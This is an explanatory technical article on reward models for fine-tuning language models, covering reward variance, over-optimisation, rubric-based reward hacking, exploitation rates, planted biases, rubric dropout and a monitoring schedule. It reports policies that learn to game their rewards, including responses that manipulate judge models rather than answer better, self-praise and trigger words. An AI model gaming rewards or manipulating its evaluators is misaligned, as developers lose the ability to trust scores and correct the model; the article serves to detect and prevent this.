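Suppose a policy gives the pupil one of three replies, each a third of the time. Assume that the tutor's question is the best reply, the bare answer "5/6" is second, and "2/5 is right, well done" is the worst. Model A ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. Model B puts the last two in the wrong order.

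| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the question | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Score for 5/6 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Score for "2/5 is right, well done" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.096 |
| Chance of the question after one update | 34% | 81% |

The last row assumes a very simple policy, with one adjustable number for each reply. The chance of a reply is proportional to e raised to the power of its number. Each update changes the number by:

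step size × chance of the reply × (score − average score)

With a step size of 10, Model A raises the question's number by 10 × 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.03, while Model B raises it by 10 × 1/3 × 0.433 = 1.44. The policy therefore learns much faster to ask the question when trained with Model B, despite that model's mistake.

Multiplying all of Model A's scores by 40 would remove most of this difference, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Even after rescaling, a reward model can have low variance on a particular policy's responses. For example, it might score fluent and garbled text very differently but give any two fluent replies almost the same score. A policy that only writes fluently would learn little from it, while a weaker policy might learn a lot. This is one reason the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

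Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower limit on the training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, if everything else stays the same. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this limit ten times as long. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because Model A would pick the question every time.

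The researchers tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. One reward model was perfectly accurate, but the researchers had deliberately made its scores close together, which gave it low reward variance. It improved Pythia more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy alone was negative, though the researchers acknowledge that this depends on which reward models they included.

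The "ground truth" in this experiment was ArmoRM, another reward model, so the results show how fast training raises a policy's ArmoRM score. The theory is also about speed. With enough training, a policy trained on a slow reward model may catch up with one trained on a fast reward model, and a fast but inaccurate reward model can eventually make the policy worse. In another experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance, and training on it raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the best policy.

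Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model mistakes help training. A policy that usually writes 5/6 and rarely asks the question can get stuck on 5/6 for a long time if the reward model correctly gives that answer a middling score. A score that is too low, like Model B's, moves the policy away from 5/6. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a reply the policy almost never writes.

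Shang and colleagues therefore developed versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each mistake would do in training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were sometimes still weak.

### A validation that a small team can afford

A small team can't train policies with dozens of reward models, but it can check a few candidates on its own prompts. For a writing or tutoring assistant, this could take five steps:

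1. Collect 200 prompts from users who have agreed to this use, and have the current policy write 16 responses to each.
2. Score the responses with four candidate reward models, and add a simple rule that always picks the longest response. Put each candidate's scores on a common scale and look at how much they vary within a prompt. A candidate whose scores barely vary may still be useful for selection, but will probably train the policy slowly.
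3. For each prompt, show people the response that a candidate ranked highest and a random one of the other 15, without saying which is which. If they prefer the candidate's choice about half the time, the candidate is no better than picking at random. Teachers should do this for a tutor.
4. Use the two best candidates, and one that did worse, for short training runs from the policy that the team plans to release. Save a copy of the policy halfway through each run and at the end.
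5. Have people compare responses from each saved copy with the starting policy's responses to 200 new prompts.

Step 3 requires at most 1,000 comparisons, and fewer if candidates pick the same responses. Step 5 requires 1,200. If each comparison takes two minutes, the two steps take up to about 73 hours of work. The team should decide in advance what result would rule out a candidate, and repeat one training run to see how much the outcome varies by chance.

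With 200 comparisons, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if people prefer one policy 60% of the time. Detecting a 56% preference, like the one between the best and worst policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment, would take about 545 comparisons. The team should therefore treat small differences as ties and choose the cheaper reward model.

Three training runs are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but they can show that a reward model damages the policy. If the reward model with the highest test score damages the policy, the team should rebuild the test with responses from its own policy before using it to choose another reward model.

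## Detecting when training exploits the reward

A reward model's test pairs contain responses written before training began. Training changes how the policy writes, and after enough updates, most of its responses may be of a kind that was rare in the test.

Suppose a tutoring reward model overrates any reply that contains the words "great thinking". If 1% of the test replies contain them, the fault changes few test results. A policy trained with this reward model may also start by using the words in 1% of its replies, but if each update raises the odds of using them by 5%, the share grows to 57% after 100 updates and 99% after 200. Something similar may have ruined the policy that Lai and colleagues trained with RRM-32B.

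How often a reward is wrong matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, from 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the training questions. The policy couldn't learn to trigger these errors, and it still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% for correct rewards. In another, the word "python" could trigger a wrong acceptance. A policy can learn to write that word, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% for a correct checker. Most of this evidence comes from maths, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

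### Over-optimisation against a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

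They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, averaged over responses the trained policy writes. In their experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point raised the smaller model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

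The gold model made it easy to measure quality throughout training, but its scores are consistent, while people disagree and change their minds. The experiment therefore can't show when people would have started to dislike the responses. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later found a formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, but they also used a large reward model as the gold standard.

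A policy can also learn to exploit the gold model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges gave only a score, the policies' gold scores rose and then fell, as usual. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the responses, they found text that manipulated the judges instead of better answers. A developer who watched only the scores would have missed this, because one such policy also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public test judged by GPT-4.1.

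### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies trained with rubrics. Their reward extends the earlier rubric score to undesirable criteria:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight of all criteria

The earlier rubric for the fractions replies has weights of 3, 2 and 2. Adding an undesirable criterion, "says that 2/5 is right", with weight 1 brings the total weight to 8. The bare answer, 5/6, meets the first criterion and avoids the undesirable one, so it scores (3 + 1) / 8 = 0.5. The tutor's question scores 8 / 8 = 1.

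The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses to 300 test questions. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training.

They then looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at this check but not at the previous one:

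exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 0.4. If those four had weight 3 and the other six had weight 1, the rate would be 12 / 18 = 0.67. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited.

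| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't prevent the problem.

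A rise in the share of new credits that are false is more informative than its starting level, because a weak verifier makes random mistakes from the start, and some of them will look like new credits even if the policy has learned nothing. But the rate can also rise because real progress slows. If 60 new credits are sound and 40 are false, the rate is 40%. If the sound ones drop to 20 and the false ones stay at 40, the rate is 67%, although the policy causes no more errors. Developers should record the number of false credits as well as the rate.

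Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in its appendix give a loss of 19%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level. These results support the panel's finding, although HealthBench also relies on a language model to apply its rubrics.

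The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds of verifier error:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion is "asks about the size of the pieces and leaves the sum to the pupil", and the verifier credits a reply that asks the question but also gives the answer.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion is "explains why you can't add the denominators", and the verifier credits a reply that says you can't but doesn't explain why.
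- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion is "introduces a common denominator", and the verifier credits a reply that discusses denominators in general.

The fractions examples are illustrations, since the study used medical and science questions. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting criteria that contain an "and" would be an easy way to try to reduce the first kind.

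### When the rubric itself is at fault

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. On 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong verifier. The three panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the same responses without it.

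The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and a longer response has more chances both to mention what the rubric lists and to be wrong.

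The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. Without the rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. On HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. That fits the explanation, but the questions also differed. A better test would be to train two policies on the same questions, one with a rubric that puts more weight on avoiding errors, and ask doctors to compare the results.

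HealthBench didn't reveal this second problem. The policy trained with the strong verifier gained about 10 points on it, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A rubric-based test can share the faults of the rubric used in training.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong judges at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

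gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.60 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.10, which means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When the gap stops shrinking or starts to widen, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

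In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the weak-verifier runs, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. The researchers also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the gap and the panel's score, but any two measures that improve for most of a run will be highly correlated, so the timing is better evidence that the gap tracks the panel's score.

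In these runs, stopping on time would have made little difference to the panel's score. In the weak-verifier medical run, the score fell only from 37.9% at step 250 to 36.0% at step 450. The signal also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in medicine.

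### Planted biases

Warning systems are hard to test in ordinary training because nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. A judge scored each response against its rubric, and the researchers added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. They tried four features on two datasets. They marked the start of exploitation as the point when the bonus made up a large enough part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses.

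| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A certain format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |

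The policies didn't exploit the other two combinations during training. A 100-step trial would have revealed only two of the six cases, so a developer who chooses a reward model after short runs still has to monitor the full run.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses early in training, with 1 meaning equally common. Features that appeared mostly in unsuccessful responses took longer to exploit, probably because the rest of the reward discouraged them at first. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could look for features that are harmless at first and receive slightly too much reward.

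A general test may miss the damage caused by exploiting the reward. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1%, compared with 47.4% for one trained without the bonus. But after training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher of the two on Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a judge model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, identifies a feature the policy is likely exploiting, and narrows down when that feature began to spread. The best version detected all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately each missed three. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison can't measure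 how often the agent raises false alarms. Real biases may also be weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and several may occur together.

### Rubric Dropout

A developer can also try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always leaving at least three. All responses to the same prompt in that step are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. If half the criteria are removed each time, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well organised" earns that credit only about half the time.

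The researchers first measured the problem without dropout. Every 20 steps, they had two models grade responses to questions from a separate test. One was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and the other was the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a Qwen3-8B policy trained on medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

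The table shows Claude's scores with and without dropout.

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average for steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average for steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would give a policy that scores about 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't check often or doesn't trust the judge to identify the best point. Removing about 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than it was without dropout.

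The medical evidence is weak because nearly every result comes from a single run. Two runs with 50% dropout on medical questions, using a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The main results report the first run's 3-point gain, but the second run showed no gain. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also needs repeating.

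A variation called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria measure the same thing and ordinary dropout removes each independently with 50% probability, it removes both only 25% of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50%. Claude's late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing a Block Dropout run with the weaker of the two medical runs above. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9 points.

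### What a panel of models can prove

A panel protects against one judge's peculiarities, but its members may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes with the same information was:

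9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, a panel of three would provide about 1.7 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. The exact figures won't carry over, because people disagreed on many of the items and grading a rubric is a different task. But a unanimous verdict from three or nine models is clearly weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

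Mahmoud and colleagues compared their own judges with medical and science experts, using rubrics and responses from outside the training experiments. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

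The panel was therefore hardly better than the strong verifier at matching experts. When the strong verifier credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, either could be right, so the exploitation rate of 15% to 21% may include many of the panel's own mistakes. For the same reason, the researchers go too far in calling their rates lower bounds. The rise from 39% to 65% under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation, because a fixed tendency by the panel to reject too much wouldn't by itself produce an increase. But the panel could also have become less accurate as the responses grew longer.

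Human experts should judge some criteria on which the verifier and panel disagree, to find out which of the two is usually right. They should also judge some on which all the models agree, because shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed. If experts checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found 9% wrong, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

People also need to compare whole responses without seeing the rubric, since it may leave out what matters most. They should be able to report problems that nobody asked about, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

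### A monitoring routine

Before training, the developer should test the verifier with known tricks, such as self-praise, irrelevant padding and answers that meet only half of a criterion. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) proposes predicting which of these tricks a policy will exploit, so that developers can reject unsuitable judges before training. The developer should also set aside 300 prompts for monitoring and decide what will trigger a pause in training.

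For a run of several hundred steps, the following schedule would be reasonable:

| Measure | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training score, response length and repeated phrases | Every step | One feature spreads quickly among high-scoring responses |
| Panel's score, exploitation rate and number of false credits | Every 25 steps | The training score rises, but the panel's score stays below its best for three checks |
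| Gap between probabilities with and without the rubric | Every 25 steps | The gap stops shrinking or widens |
| Judge models' comparison with the original policy, without the rubric | Every 100 steps | The judges prefer the original policy |
| People's blind comparison of 200 pairs of responses | Halfway, after any warning, and before release | People don't prefer the newer policy |

If a judge can grade a whole rubric in one call, a panel of three needs 900 calls per check, or 17,100 for a run with 19 checks. A smaller team could use one strong judge from a different company than the verifier's and spend some of the money saved on human comparisons.

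The developer should save a copy of the policy at every check. A warning should pause the run, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because scores on 300 prompts vary by chance. People can compare the latest copy with the one that had the panel's highest score. If they prefer the latest copy, training can continue. If they prefer the earlier copy or show no clear preference, the developer should return to the earlier copy. If they also prefer the original policy to the earlier copy, the whole run has failed, even if its scores are high.

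Before restarting training, the developer should read high-scoring responses from early and late in the run side by side, find the feature that spread, and correct the rubric or verifier. Training should resume from a copy of the model saved before the feature became common, because later copies have already learned to produce it. Each time the developer changes the rubric to satisfy the panel, the panel's score becomes a less independent measure of quality. The final comparison should therefore use new prompts and people who took no part in these corrections.
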